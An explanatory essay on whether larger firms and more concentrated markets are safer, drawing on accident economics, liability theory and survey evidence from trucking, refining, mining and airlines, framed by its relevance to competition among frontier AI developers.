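# Does Firm Size Predict Safety? Evidence from Hazardous Industries and Its Relevance to Frontier AI Developers

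## What firm size, safety spending and accident rates mean

Economists and safety researchers ask whether large companies have fewer accidents than small ones for the same amount of risky work, and whether industries with few competitors are safer than those with many. People who study frontier AI, the most capable current AI models, now ask the same questions. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a post by the research group AI Impacts, gives a common argument for having fewer competitors: a single safety-conscious company with a clear lead could move cautiously, while several leading companies might take less care as they try to get ahead of each other. A mathematical model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports this argument. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms leads them to shift resources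 from safety toward speed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead models companies that build products on another company's AI model, and finds that competition generally leads the product makers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Theory therefore supports both sides. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking in early 2025, so the report drew on economic theory and on other industries such as early commercial aviation. Chemicals, trucking, mining, pharmaceuticals and airlines have long accident records, and a few definitions are needed to read the studies of them.

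### Firms, sites and markets

A firm is a whole company, including every site and subsidiary it controls. A site is one physical workplace, such as a mine, a plant or a depot. American statisticians use different terms. In *Establishment, firm, or enterprise*, Sadeghi, Talan and Clayton (2016) call a site an "establishment" and the whole company an "enterprise". They use "firm" for everything that reports under one employer tax number, which may be only part of a big company. They counted 6.7 million establishments and 4.7 million enterprises in the US private sector in March 2011. Most companies have a single site, so the choice of unit makes no difference for them, but it matters for the largest companies. About 8,000 enterprises, fewer than one in 500, had 1,000 or more employees, and they employed 44% of the private-sector workforce.

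A 40-person depot owned by a national trucking company is a small workplace within a large firm. A researcher who sorts workplaces by headcount will group it with family businesses, while one who sorts them by the size of the company that owns them will group it with large firms. The two researchers can reach opposite conclusions about size and both be right, because they are measuring different things.

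The better unit is the one at which people make the decisions that cause or prevent accidents, and this can be hard to identify even inside one company. In March 2005 an accident at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, then examined all five of BP's American refineries. It found that head office left much to plant managers' discretion and that each refinery had its own safety culture, but that all five shared some weaknesses, so neither the refinery nor the whole company is clearly the right unit.

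Researchers most often measure firm size by number of employees. The Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses Glossary* also does this, defining an enterprise's size as the total employment of all its establishments. Other researchers use sales, miles driven or flights. A company can be large by one measure and small by another. A refinery has few workers for the amount of damage it could do. A company that contracts out its most dangerous jobs reduces its headcount without reducing the danger at its sites, and a trucking company that doubles its prices can double its sales without adding trucks.

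Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. Unlike firm size, it describes the market as a whole. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), or Herfindahl index, which is calculated by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the results (Department of Justice, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*). The index is close to zero when a market has many small firms and 10,000 when it has only one.

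Suppose one firm in a market has 25% of sales and five others have 15% each. The index is 25² + 5 × 15² = 625 + 1,125 = 1,750. If two of the smaller firms merge and keep all their customers, the merged firm has 30% and the index rises to 25² + 30² + 3 × 15² = 625 + 900 + 675 = 2,200. American competition agencies generally call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that, so this merger makes the market highly concentrated. In such a market, the agencies presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power, and this one adds 450. Some economists write shares as fractions, which ProMarket (2024) describes as less common in official documents. On that scale, the index rises from 0.175 to 0.220.

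Firm size and market concentration can change independently, but people tend to confuse them because the merger increased both at once. A huge trucking company can be one of thousands of competitors, and a ten-person quarry can be the only seller of gravel for fifty miles. Proof that large firms have fewer accidents would not show that concentrated markets do, and the hope that having only a few large AI developers would improve safety depends on both claims.

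### Safety spending

Safety investment means the money, staff time or equipment a firm uses to prevent accidents or limit their harm. A large firm will nearly always spend more in total, so it is more useful to compare spending per worker, per mile or per dollar of sales. Even these ratios are hard to interpret. If a firm with 5,000 workers spends $10 million on safety and a firm with 100 workers spends $300,000, the large firm spends $2,000 per worker and the small one $3,000. The large firm may be neglecting its workers, or it may be spreading the cost of one training centre over more of them.

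Accountants also have trouble deciding what counts as safety spending. When a company buys a new truck that has better brakes and burns less fuel, the invoice doesn't show how much of the price was for the brakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the same point about AI companies, whose safety work is hard to separate from work that simply improves the product.

Spending also measures only what a firm puts into safety. The BP panel could not establish whether the company had ever deliberately withheld safety money to cut costs. It concluded that BP had not always put adequate resources where its refineries needed them, and that head office had overloaded refinery staff with too many initiatives. Budget figures would not have revealed most of this. Accident records alone also cannot show whether a firm with few accidents achieved that through spending or luck.

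### Counts, rates and severity

A firm that drives more miles will usually have more crashes, so a count of accidents mostly measures how much the firm does. The accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, which is the amount of risky activity, such as miles driven, flights or hours worked.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* gives the standard American formula for workplace injury rates. The rate is the number of injuries and illnesses times 200,000 (the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year), divided by the hours employees actually worked. In the Bureau's example, a fictitious maker of construction machinery with 200 employees has 7 cases in 400,000 hours, so its rate is 7 × 200,000 / 400,000 = 3.5 cases a year per 100 full-time workers. Three of the seven cases led to time off, a transfer or lighter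 duties, so its rate for serious cases is 1.5.

The Bureau then compares this company with others in the same trade. In its illustration the average rate is 4.5 for the whole industry and 6.5 for employers with 50 to 249 workers. Within that size class, though, a quarter of workplaces have a rate of 1.9 or less and a quarter have a rate of 11.3 or more. The spread among workplaces of similar size is more than four times the gap between the size class and the industry. Size can be a genuine predictor of safety on average and still say little about any particular company. (The Bureau labels this group "firms" in one table and "establishments" in the next, which is just the confusion between company and workplace that makes studies of size hard to compare.)

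Severity is the harm that each accident does, and it can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented trucking firms over one year:

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100 million | 20 million |
| Accidents | 60 | 20 |
| Accidents per million miles | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Deaths | 6 | 1 |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 6 | 5 |

The large firm has three times as many accidents as the small firm but a 40% lower accident rate. Its death rate is slightly higher because one in ten of its accidents kills someone, compared with one in twenty at the small firm. People could therefore use this table honestly and disagree about which firm is safer, depending on whether they compare the number of accidents, the accident rate or the death rate.

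The kind of accident matters as much as the number. An occupational injury, such as a fall or a crushed hand, happens in everyday work and usually hurts one worker. A process accident is a fire, explosion or toxic release caused by loss of control over a hazardous process, and it can kill many workers and neighbours at once. A third kind harms customers, as when an airliner crashes or a patient takes a contaminated drug. Rates for this third kind are best measured per flight or per dose, because hours worked have little to do with the number of people at risk.

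Success in preventing one kind of accident does not carry over to another. BP had cut its personal injury rates substantially in the years before the panel's review, and its managers mistakenly concluded that they had process hazards under control too. The panel said this "created a false sense of confidence". Handrails, boots and careful habits reduce slips and falls, but preventing explosions depends on the condition of pipes, relief valves and alarms, and on how often they are inspected. A lower rate of crushed hands at large firms is therefore little evidence that they have fewer explosions, which are the closer parallel to an AI catastrophe.

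### Exposure elasticity

Researchers often summarise the link between size and accidents in a single number, the exposure elasticity. It is the percentage rise in accidents that goes with a 1% rise in exposure. The usual formula is

accidents = a × exposure^b

where a sets the general level of danger in the industry and b is the elasticity. Dividing both sides by exposure gives the accident rate:

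accident rate = a × exposure^(b−1)

If b is exactly 1, the exponent in the second line is zero, and large and small firms have the same rate. Larger firms have lower rates if b is below 1 and higher rates if it is above 1. With b = 0.8, a firm with twice the exposure of another has 1.74 times the accidents and a 13% lower rate, and a firm with ten times the exposure has a 37% lower rate. With b = 1.1, doubling the exposure raises the rate by about 7%. The two trucking firms above differ by a factor of five in miles and three in accidents, which gives b ≈ 0.68.

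The benchmark for b is 1. A study that reports "accidents rise significantly with firm size" may have shown only that b is above zero. That is nearly always true, and large firms could still be much safer.

The formula can also be used to estimate how a merger would change total accidents. If ten equal firms became one that did the same total amount of work and had the number of accidents the formula predicts for its size, total accidents would change by a factor of 10^(b−1). With b = 0.8, they would fall by 37%. This estimate assumes that size itself causes the lower rate, which a curve fitted to a cross-section of firms cannot establish.

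Random errors in measuring exposure can also make large firms look safer than they are. When firms guess their mileage, for example, the errors push the estimate of b toward zero. In an industry where size makes no difference, the estimate will then be a little below the true value of 1.

### What can distort the comparison

A confounder is a third factor that is linked to both firm size and accidents. The most common one is the hazard of the work. Suppose that both trucking firms in the table have 0.5 accidents per million miles on highways and 1.5 in cities. The large firm does 90% of its driving on highways, so it has 45 highway accidents and 15 city ones. The small firm splits its miles evenly, so it has 5 and 15. These add up to the table's totals of 60 and 20. The large firm's accident rate is 40% lower only because of the roads it uses, and a merger between the two would prevent no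 accidents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises employers to compare themselves with others that do similar work, largely for this reason. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if somebody has recorded them.

Safety can also affect firm size. A carrier with a good safety record wins contracts and grows. A bad accident can bankrupt a small firm and remove it from the next year's data, so data on the remaining small firms understate how dangerous small firms are.

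Two research designs address part of this problem. Researchers who use fixed effects compare each firm with itself over time, to see whether its accident rate falls in years when it is larger. This controls for differences between firms that stay constant, but not for anything that changes along with size, such as a move into highway freight in the year the firm expands. In a natural experiment, researchers compare accidents at firms affected by an outside change, such as a tariff cut or a court ruling, with accidents at unaffected firms. This is persuasive if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path, though the change often alters competition or liability without changing firm size.

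Neither design helps much if the accident figures are wrong. Injury statistics like the Bureau's start from a log that employers keep themselves. If two firms both have a true rate of 4 injuries per 100 workers, but the large one records 90% of them and the small one records half, the published rates are 3.6 and 2.0. The large firm looks almost twice as dangerous because it records more of its injuries. The bias can also go the other way, for instance if a large firm pays managers a bonus for low injury numbers. Deaths are much harder to leave out of the log than sprains, so death rates are more trustworthy. But deaths are rarer, and the worst accidents are so rare that they are almost useless for comparing firms.

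Suppose a refinery has a disaster on average once in 1,000 years of operation. A firm with five refineries accumulates 50 refinery-years in a decade and has a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster in that time. A rival whose five refineries are twice as dangerous has a 90% chance, so after ten years usually neither firm will have had one. At the usual 95% confidence level, 50 refinery-years without a disaster cannot rule out a true rate of one in 17 years, which is nearly 60 times the first firm's actual rate. A company with 50 refineries as safe as the first firm's has a 39% chance of at least one disaster in the decade because it runs more of them, and it may end up with the worst reputation of the three.

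Researchers can pool many firms over many years, which helps if the firms are alike and the technology doesn't change. Or they can count milder events, such as leaks and small fires, which are common enough to compare. That works only if the milder events have the same causes as the disasters, and BP's managers made a similar assumption about injuries. The panel added that a long stretch without a process accident can be dangerous, because once people "forget to be afraid" they stop maintaining the controls.

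## Why size could make a firm safer or less safe

Economists usually treat safety as a decision about costs. A firm chooses its safety spending, s, to make this total as small as possible:

s + p(s) × L

Here p(s) is the chance of an accident, which falls as safety spending s rises, and L is the loss the firm itself would bear from one. The firm keeps spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar. The best level of spending for society is found the same way, but using the full loss, including uncompensated harm to workers, customers and neighbours. Whenever L is smaller than the full loss, the firm has a reason to spend too little.

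L includes the costs that Oi lists in *On the Economics of Industrial Safety*: wrecked machinery, interrupted production, recruiting and training replacements, and the higher wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. It also includes fines, lawsuits, insurance premiums and lost customers.

In the simplest version of the model, size makes no difference. A company that owns ten identical plants and protects each one separately faces the same choice ten times, so it spends the same amount per plant as the owner of a single plant. It has ten times as many accidents and an exposure elasticity of 1. Size matters only if joint ownership changes how much prevention costs, how much of the loss the firm bears, or how well its managers choose.

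### Fixed costs

Some safety measures cost about the same however much work a firm does. Suppose a monitoring system costs $2 million a year and reduces accident losses by 10%. It would save $5 million a year for a firm with $50 million in annual losses but only $500,000 for a firm with $5 million, so only the first firm should buy it. The system pays for itself once annual losses exceed $20 million.

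If one safety programme protects all of a firm's N plants, the firm chooses its safety spending s to minimise s + N × p(s) × L, where p(s) is the chance of an accident at each plant and L is the loss from an accident. Suppose doubling s halves p(s). A firm with four times as many plants as its rival will then spend twice as much in total but half as much per plant, and its accident rate per plant will be half as high. It will have twice as many accidents in total, so the exposure elasticity is 0.5. Because the larger firm has a lower accident rate while spending less per plant, spending per worker is a poor test of this theory.

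Oi calls this possibility "increasing returns" to accident prevention and compares it with a 1972 survey of New York workplaces. Only 7.6% of workplaces with 100 to 249 employees had any safety staff, compared with 37.5% of those with 10,000 or more, but larger workplaces had fewer safety staff per employee. Increasing returns could explain how they still had lower injury rates. Oi thought, however, that each safety worker would have to be implausibly productive to account for the difference.

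Small firms can also avoid fixed costs by hiring a consultant or buying a system from a supplier that serves hundreds of customers. The advantage of size should therefore be greatest for safety work that firms can't buy, such as research into a hazard that only a few of them face. The advantage should also shrink as firms grow, because a firm that already has every worthwhile system gains little from getting larger.

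### Limited liability

A firm cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a $1 million precaution cuts the chance of an accident from 5% to 2%, and the accident would do $100 million of harm. The precaution is worth $3 million to society. A firm with $50 million in assets can lose only $50 million, so the precaution is worth $1.5 million to it, and it buys the precaution. A firm with $10 million in assets does not, because the precaution is worth only $300,000 to it. The precaution is worth buying only for firms with more than about $33 million in assets.

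Shavell (1986) formalized this argument in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. In Shavell's model, when firms are liable for every accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets. Judgment-proof firms may also enter businesses that are too dangerous to be worthwhile.

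A large firm can be judgment-proof too, if the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. If the accident in the example caused $10 billion of harm, the precaution would be worth $300 million to society but only $30 million to a firm with $1 billion in assets. Shavell describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

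A negligence rule can narrow the gap between small and large firms. The calculations above assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. If courts consider the $1 million precaution reasonable, a firm that buys it escapes liability. A firm with $25 million in assets would then buy the precaution, because it removes a 5% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $1.25 million. Under strict liability, the same precaution would reduce the firm's expected loss by only $750,000. The minimum assets at which a firm would buy the precaution therefore fall from about $33 million to $20 million, provided that courts can tell which firms were careful.

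Insurance can also help, though small firms have the least reason to buy it. If a firm with $10 million buys $100 million of cover, nine-tenths of its premium pays for losses it would never have had to bear. A law could require the firm to buy cover. In Shavell's model, this leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe precautions and set premiums to match, but a fully insured firm takes no care if they cannot.

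In practice, insurers have often given little weight to a firm's own record when setting premiums. Oi suggests that premiums for injury compensation followed a firm's own record mainly among the largest employers. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) reports that airline premiums usually depended on the whole industry's record. An airline's L is smaller when its rivals share the cost of its accidents.

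Later economists found exceptions to the rule that more assets mean more care. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that the rule can fail when precautions cost money. If a firm spends $1 million on safety and then goes bankrupt after an accident, its victims have $1 million less to claim. Because the victims have in effect paid for part of the precaution, the firm may even spend too much on safety. In the example, this moves the dividing line only from $33.3 million to $32.7 million.

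*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) found that firms overspend only on measures that make accidents less likely, and neglect measures that only limit the damage. Suppose a firm faces a 5% chance of an accident, and a $1 million blast wall would reduce the harm from $100 million to $60 million. The wall would prevent $2 million in expected harm. A firm with $50 million would lose everything in an accident with or without the wall, so it has no financial reason to build one. Only a firm with at least $80 million would build it. If this is right, rich and poor firms should differ more clearly in how bad their accidents are than in how many they have.

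A large company can also put its most dangerous plant in a subsidiary that owns very little. Unless courts would make the parent company pay for an accident, the subsidiary has the incentives of a small firm. Changes in liability law are therefore a good test of the theory.

### Reputation and future profits

Customers can penalise an unsafe firm even if courts do not. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagine a market without legal enforcement, in which customers discover a product's quality only after buying it. A firm that secretly cuts quality makes a quick profit and then loses all its future sales. Klein and Leffler show that, even if every customer hears about the cheating at once, this threat deters the firm only if those future sales would be profitable. A firm that earns nothing above the costs it could recover by leaving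 the market has no profit to lose by cheating.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculates the price that keeps firms honest:

price = c + r × (c − c₀)

where c is the cost of making the good product, c₀ is the cost of making the worst one that can be sold, and r is the interest rate per period. Suppose a safe product costs $100 to make, an unsafe one costs $80, and the interest rate is 10% a year. The price must be at least $102. An honest firm then earns $2 a year for ever, which is worth $22 today, and a cheat earns $22 once.

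That premium is small, but it grows quickly when customers are slow to notice the product's true quality. The price must be about $112 if they take five years to find out, and $120 if they have only a 10% chance of finding out each year. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something customers may find hard to judge even after buying the product.

Size does not obviously make a firm less likely to cheat on quality, because doubling a firm's size doubles both what it could gain from cheating and what it could lose. Klein and Leffler suggest in a footnote that a large firm's customers are more likely to have friends and relatives who also bought from it, so they hear about poor quality sooner. A company may also lose customers at its other sites after an accident at one of them. And if the public blames the whole industry for an accident, a firm with 40% of sales bears 40% of the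 loss, while the competitors of a firm with 1% bear nearly all of it.

A firm's concern for its reputation does little to protect people who aren't its customers, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. It can be weak protection even for customers. Moses and Savage cite research showing that crashes had little long-term effect on which airlines people chose, apparently because crashes are rare and seem random. Reputation also doesn't restrain a firm that expects to close soon.

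### Cash shortages and gambling near bankruptcy

A firm in financial trouble may cut back on safety because it lacks the money, or because its owners would rather take the risk. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, lists both, along with reputation, as ways an airline's finances could affect its safety.

A shortage of cash can make a firm less safe because lenders notice a missed payment immediately, while a missed inspection usually has no visible effect for months or years. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rise with debt and after unexpected losses of cash, and fall after unexpected gains. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety also got worse when firms broke the terms of their loans and their creditors pushed them to cut costs.

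Debt can also give shareholders a reason to gamble on safety. Suppose a firm would have $60 million after paying for maintenance, and owes lenders $55 million. Skipping the maintenance would save $5 million but bring a 10% chance of an accident costing $60 million. If the firm had no debt, its owners would do the maintenance, because skipping it would reduce their average wealth from $60 million to $59 million. With the debt, shareholders keep $5 million if the firm does the maintenance. If it doesn't, they have a 90% chance of $10 million and a 10% chance of nothing, or $9 million on average, because the lenders absorb most of the loss. *The Effects of Imminent Bankruptcy on Stockholder Risk Preferences and Behavior* (Golbe, 1981) makes the general point that a wider spread of outcomes raises shareholders' average return because their losses are capped.

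The evidence for gambling is mixed. *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety* (Filer and Golbe, 2003) studied plants in thirteen American industries from 1972 to 1987. Among firms with the lowest profit margins, those with higher margins had safer workplaces, as the cash-shortage theory predicts. But when margins were low, firms with more debt also had safer workplaces, the opposite of what gambling predicts. *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model* (Berg and Heider, 2024) offers a possible reason: firms with a medium amount of debt avoid risk so that they can keep borrowing cheaply. In the paper's data, firms with either little debt or a lot took more risk.

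More money doesn't always make a firm safer either. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied American metal mines and found that rises in world metal prices increased both injuries and violations of safety rules. When prices are high, a mine loses more money by stopping work for a repair. Extra cash reduced injuries when it came without making production more valuable, but in a boom the pressure to produce outweighed this effect.

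Large firms can often borrow more easily than small ones and move money from a profitable site to a struggling one, which should protect their safety budgets in a bad year. However, a large firm with heavy debts may be worse off than a small one with none. Finances may therefore also confound comparisons of firms by size.

### Regulators and political influence

Rose notes that an airline's compliance with safety rules depends on what compliance costs, how likely inspectors are to detect a violation, and how large the penalty is. Suppose a repair costs $50,000 and the fine for skipping it is $200,000. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is $20,000, so a firm that cares only about money skips the repair. If the chance is 50%, the expected fine is $100,000, so the firm makes the repair.

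Large firms are probably more likely to be inspected. One visit to a large site covers more workers, and an agency that can make 100 visits a year can visit each of 20 firms five times, or each of 200 firms once every two years. Moses and Savage make a similar point about airlines, where more carriers may require more inspectors. Closer attention should make large firms safer, but it will also add violations to their records, so violation counts may make them look less safe than they are.

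Size can also make a firm less safe by making it harder to regulate. A $200,000 fine means little to a company with billions in sales, and officials may hesitate to close a plant that employs much of a town. A large company can also afford to lobby for weaker rules. If it succeeds, those rules also apply to its smaller competitors, so a comparison of large and small firms in the same industry would miss the resulting harm.

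### Complexity, distance and hazard in one place

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument that accidents come from the way a system is built. He was concerned with systems whose parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned for, and which have so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone understands it. One of his main cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open while an indicator led the operators to believe it had closed. Perrow thought serious accidents in such systems were inevitable in the long run, and that extra safety devices could make things worse by adding more parts that could interact.

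The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Most pairs never cause trouble, but nobody can check them all. Perrow's argument is about complex systems, but a large company doesn't necessarily run one. A trucking firm with 5,000 trucks has 5,000 fairly separate hazards, since a crash in Ohio doesn't cause one in Texas. His theory therefore predicts that size is more dangerous in refining or nuclear power than in trucking, and that the size of the plant matters more than the size of the company.

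A large firm can be less safe because its owners and directors are further from the work. The owner of a ten-person workshop sees a broken machine guard and may be standing next to it. The directors of a large company depend on reports, and the BP panel's findings on Texas City show how badly head office can misread them. Managers also change jobs. If a plant has a 1% chance of a disaster each year, a manager who spends too little on safety and stays for three years has a 97% chance of leaving before one happens, and may be promoted for the money saved.

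Some of Oi's figures fit this idea. In primary metals, workplaces with fewer than 20 employees had about 30 injuries per million hours worked in 1968–70. The rate rose to about 54 in those with 50 to 99 employees and then fell to under 3 in those with 2,500 or more. Oi conjectures that the rate was low in the smallest workplaces because employers and workers had close personal relationships. But employers reported injuries voluntarily at the time, so the smallest ones may have reported a smaller share of their injuries. The figures are also for individual workplaces rather than whole firms.

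Finally, a large firm may put more hazard in one place. Suppose ten small plants each have a 1% chance a year of a toxic release that kills 10 people, and one large plant storing the same total amount has a 1% chance a year of a release that kills 100. The expected number of deaths is one a year either way, but only the large plant can kill 100 people in a single accident. Even if it halved its accident rate, it would still be the greater threat of catastrophe. In a later book, *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow argued for breaking up concentrations of dangerous materials, people and corporate power. Concentrating the hazard also cancels the benefit of having more to lose, because a firm with ten times the assets and ten times the possible harm is just as judgment-proof as the smaller firm.

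### Market concentration

Market concentration could also affect safety, separately from firm size, mainly through profit margins and customers' alternatives, which have opposing effects.

Firms with fewer competitors can usually charge more. Higher margins can pay for safety, and they give a firm more future profit to protect, which Klein and Leffler's argument requires. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, adds that a firm can use its reputation for one product to assure customers of another's quality only if it has a monopoly in at least one of them. But margins can also be high in a market with many competing firms, as in Klein and Leffler's model, where customers pay extra for quality they can trust. A firm with high margins may also pay the money to its owners as dividends instead of spending it on safety.

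Weaker competition also leaves customers with fewer alternatives. In Klein and Leffler's model, firms maintain quality because customers would otherwise go elsewhere, but a monopolist's customers can only stop buying the product. If the product is electricity or an essential drug, most will keep buying it after an accident. A monopoly's high margins then give it little incentive to prevent accidents, because it doesn't expect to lose those margins if one happens.

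A monopolist may choose the wrong amount of safety even if customers can judge it perfectly, according to a 1975 paper by the economist Michael Spence that Moses and Savage cite. The monopolist pays attention to the customers who are close to giving up the product, since the others will buy anyway. It provides too little safety if those customers care less about it than the average customer does, and too much if they care more. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger, even without the pressure to be first that models of AI races include.

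The table lists what each cause predicts and which data could separate it from the others.

| Cause | Prediction | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Accident rates fall as firms grow, then level off; spending per worker may fall too | Safety systems, spending and accident rates by firm size, for similar work |
| Limited liability | Firms with few assets relative to possible harm take less care, especially in limiting damage | Accidents before and after changes in who must pay |
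| Reputation | Firms are safer where customers can see accidents and future sales are profitable | Sales after accidents; harm to customers compared with harm to neighbours |
| Cash shortage | Safety worsens when a firm loses cash, whatever its size | Accidents after unexpected gains and losses of cash |
| Gambling | Firms close to bankruptcy take more risk even when they have cash for safety | Accidents by level of debt, among firms with similar cash |
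| Regulators' attention | Firms that expect more inspections are safer but have more recorded violations | Inspections, violations and deaths, by firm size |
| Political influence | Rules and penalties are weaker where large firms dominate | Fines and rule changes compared across industries or regions |
| Complexity | Larger plants have more accidents where processes are tightly linked, but not elsewhere | Process accidents by plant size, in simple and complex industries |
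| Distance from the work | Sites are less safe when owners are remote | Accident rates at the same site before and after a change of owner |
| Hazard in one place | Larger sites have worse accidents, even if they have fewer | Deaths per accident and quantities stored, by site |
| Concentration: higher margins | Safety improves when competition weakens and profits rise | Accidents after mergers or changes in trade barriers, with profits |
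| Concentration: fewer alternatives | Safety worsens when customers cannot leave | Accidents after the same changes, by how easily customers can switch |

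## Whether larger firms spend more on safety

Few researchers have been able to measure safety spending directly. Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, but had to infer what each airline spent on safety because there was no adequate data on measures such as maintenance frequency, crew experience and aircraft age. Cohn and Wardlaw faced the same problem about 25 years later, because companies generally do not track their safety spending.

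Cohn and Wardlaw could give only examples of safety spending. Patterson-UTI, an oil and gas drilling company, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements from 2001 to 2010, or 7% of its income. In 1988, the aluminium maker Alcoa spent $4 million on improvements at a plant that had had three fatal accidents since 1971. Alcoa also limited forklifts to four miles an hour on one production floor. Slower forklifts take up workers' time, but that cost doesn't appear on an invoice.

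The available studies use three measures: total spending, spending per worker (or per mile or flight), and adoption, which is whether a firm uses a particular practice such as a safety committee. Most of the evidence on firm size is about adoption, probably because an owner can answer a yes-or-no question over the telephone without looking anything up.

### Spending in dollars

In *What do employers spend to protect the health and safety of workers?*, the Institute for Work & Health (2018) reported unusually detailed spending figures from 334 Ontario employers with 20 or more workers. The person at each company who knew most about safety estimated how many hours managers, supervisors and committee members spent on it. The researchers valued those hours at the industry's average wage, then added the cost of training, protective equipment and outside consultants, plus the share of the cost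 of any new building or machine that the employer attributed to safety. They excluded insurance premiums.

These employers spent an average of Can$1,303 per worker a year on safety. Managing and supervising safety took 58% of this, training 22%, protective equipment 14%, and new buildings and machinery 4%, so most of the money went on people's time. Mining companies spent the most, at Can$4,433 per worker, though only five took part. Construction firms averaged Can$3,626 and retailers Can$636.

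The Institute's briefing gives averages by industry but not by employer size, so it does not show whether large employers spend more per worker. The researchers also dropped some employers whose estimates were far from their industry's average. Dropping them may have removed mistakes, but it also removed some of the variation that a study of size would try to explain.

The Institute for Work & Health's follow-up study, *Estimating the financial return on employers' investments* (2022), estimates the average return on this spending at 24% for 289 manufacturers, 34% for 88 construction firms and 114% for 56 transport firms. However, the researchers looked for employers with few injuries, according to Mustard and Yanar's *Estimating the financial benefits of employers' occupational health and safety expenditures* (2023). Employers that spent as much and still had many injuries would have earned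 less, so the typical return is probably lower.

### Safety practices in small businesses

*Hazard Abatement as a Function of Firm Size* (Sims, 1988), a RAND Graduate School dissertation, used a 1983 survey of 2,000 members of the National Federation of Independent Business, an American small-business association. The survey listed 12 steps that a firm might have taken in the previous two years to reduce hazards, such as training employees, switching to less dangerous materials or hiring a safety consultant. Larger firms and firms in riskier industries were more likely to have taken such steps.

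Sims then adjusted for firms' internal characteristics, including whether they had a production foreman or designated safety staff. *Safety activities in small businesses* (Sinclair and Cunningham, 2014) reports that after this adjustment, size, industry and past inspections no longer explained a significant part of the differences between firms.

Size may still matter. A firm often hires a foreman or a safety officer because it has grown, so adjusting for these roles removes part of the effect of size. Sims concluded that larger firms did more because they were organised differently and faced different outside incentives. If that is right, a firm of 150 people with no safety officer and an unconcerned owner may do little more than a similar firm of 15. The result also applies only to riskier industries, because Sims had to drop the others after 41% of the firms in them reported no safety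 steps.

Sinclair and Cunningham partly repeated this analysis with the federation's 2002 telephone survey. They used answers from 722 firms with fewer than 250 employees, in all industries. Respondents said whether their firm inspected its workplace, covered safety when new employees started, had written safety rules and had a safety committee. They also said whether the owner or manager had attended safety training in the past year, and whether the firm had sent an employee to any. The table gives the average number of yes answers out of six.

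| Employees | All industries | Manufacturing | Construction | Retail | Financial services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 10–19 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 20–249 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

In most industries, larger firms adopt more safety practices than smaller ones, so the overall pattern is not just a result of larger firms doing more dangerous work. Manufacturers with fewer than ten employees reported fewer safety practices than retailers with 20 or more, even though manufacturing had about twice the injury rate.

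Sinclair and Cunningham also estimated how well each factor predicted adoption when the others were held constant. A firm with one standard deviation more employees than another reported 0.28 standard deviations more practices, which is about 0.4 of a practice. On the same scale, the figure was 0.27 for an inspection in the past five years by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, or its state equivalent. It was 0.19 for the industry's injury rate and 0.12 for the owner's belief that the industry was dangerous. The whole model explained 27% of the variation between firms. It did not include a firm's own past injuries, so it cannot show whether owners act after someone gets hurt.

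The score for inspections fits the theory that regulators' attention makes firms safer, but inspectors may also choose to visit more dangerous firms. The answers are also doubtful. Nearly 35% of firms reported an inspection in the past five years, but normal inspection rates imply less than 10%, so owners may be wrong about their safety practices too.

Some of the questions also favour larger firms. Suppose every employee has a 2% chance of going on a safety course in a given year. A firm with 5 employees then has a 10% chance of sending at least one, and a firm with 100 has an 87% chance, although both train the same share of their staff on average. Sinclair and Cunningham themselves doubt that it makes sense to recommend a safety committee to a firm with fewer than five employees.

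### Safety technology in large trucking firms

Almost all the firms in the 2002 survey had fewer than 100 employees, so it provides little evidence about whether firms keep adding precautions once they are large. In *Safety Technology Adoption Patterns in the U.S. Motor Carrier Industry*, Cantor, Corsi and Grimm (2006) surveyed the largest American trucking companies and concluded that larger firms with wide operations led in adopting safety technology. The detailed results in Cantor's dissertation, *Risk Mitigation in the Supply Chain* (2006), support the link with wide operations much better than the link with size.

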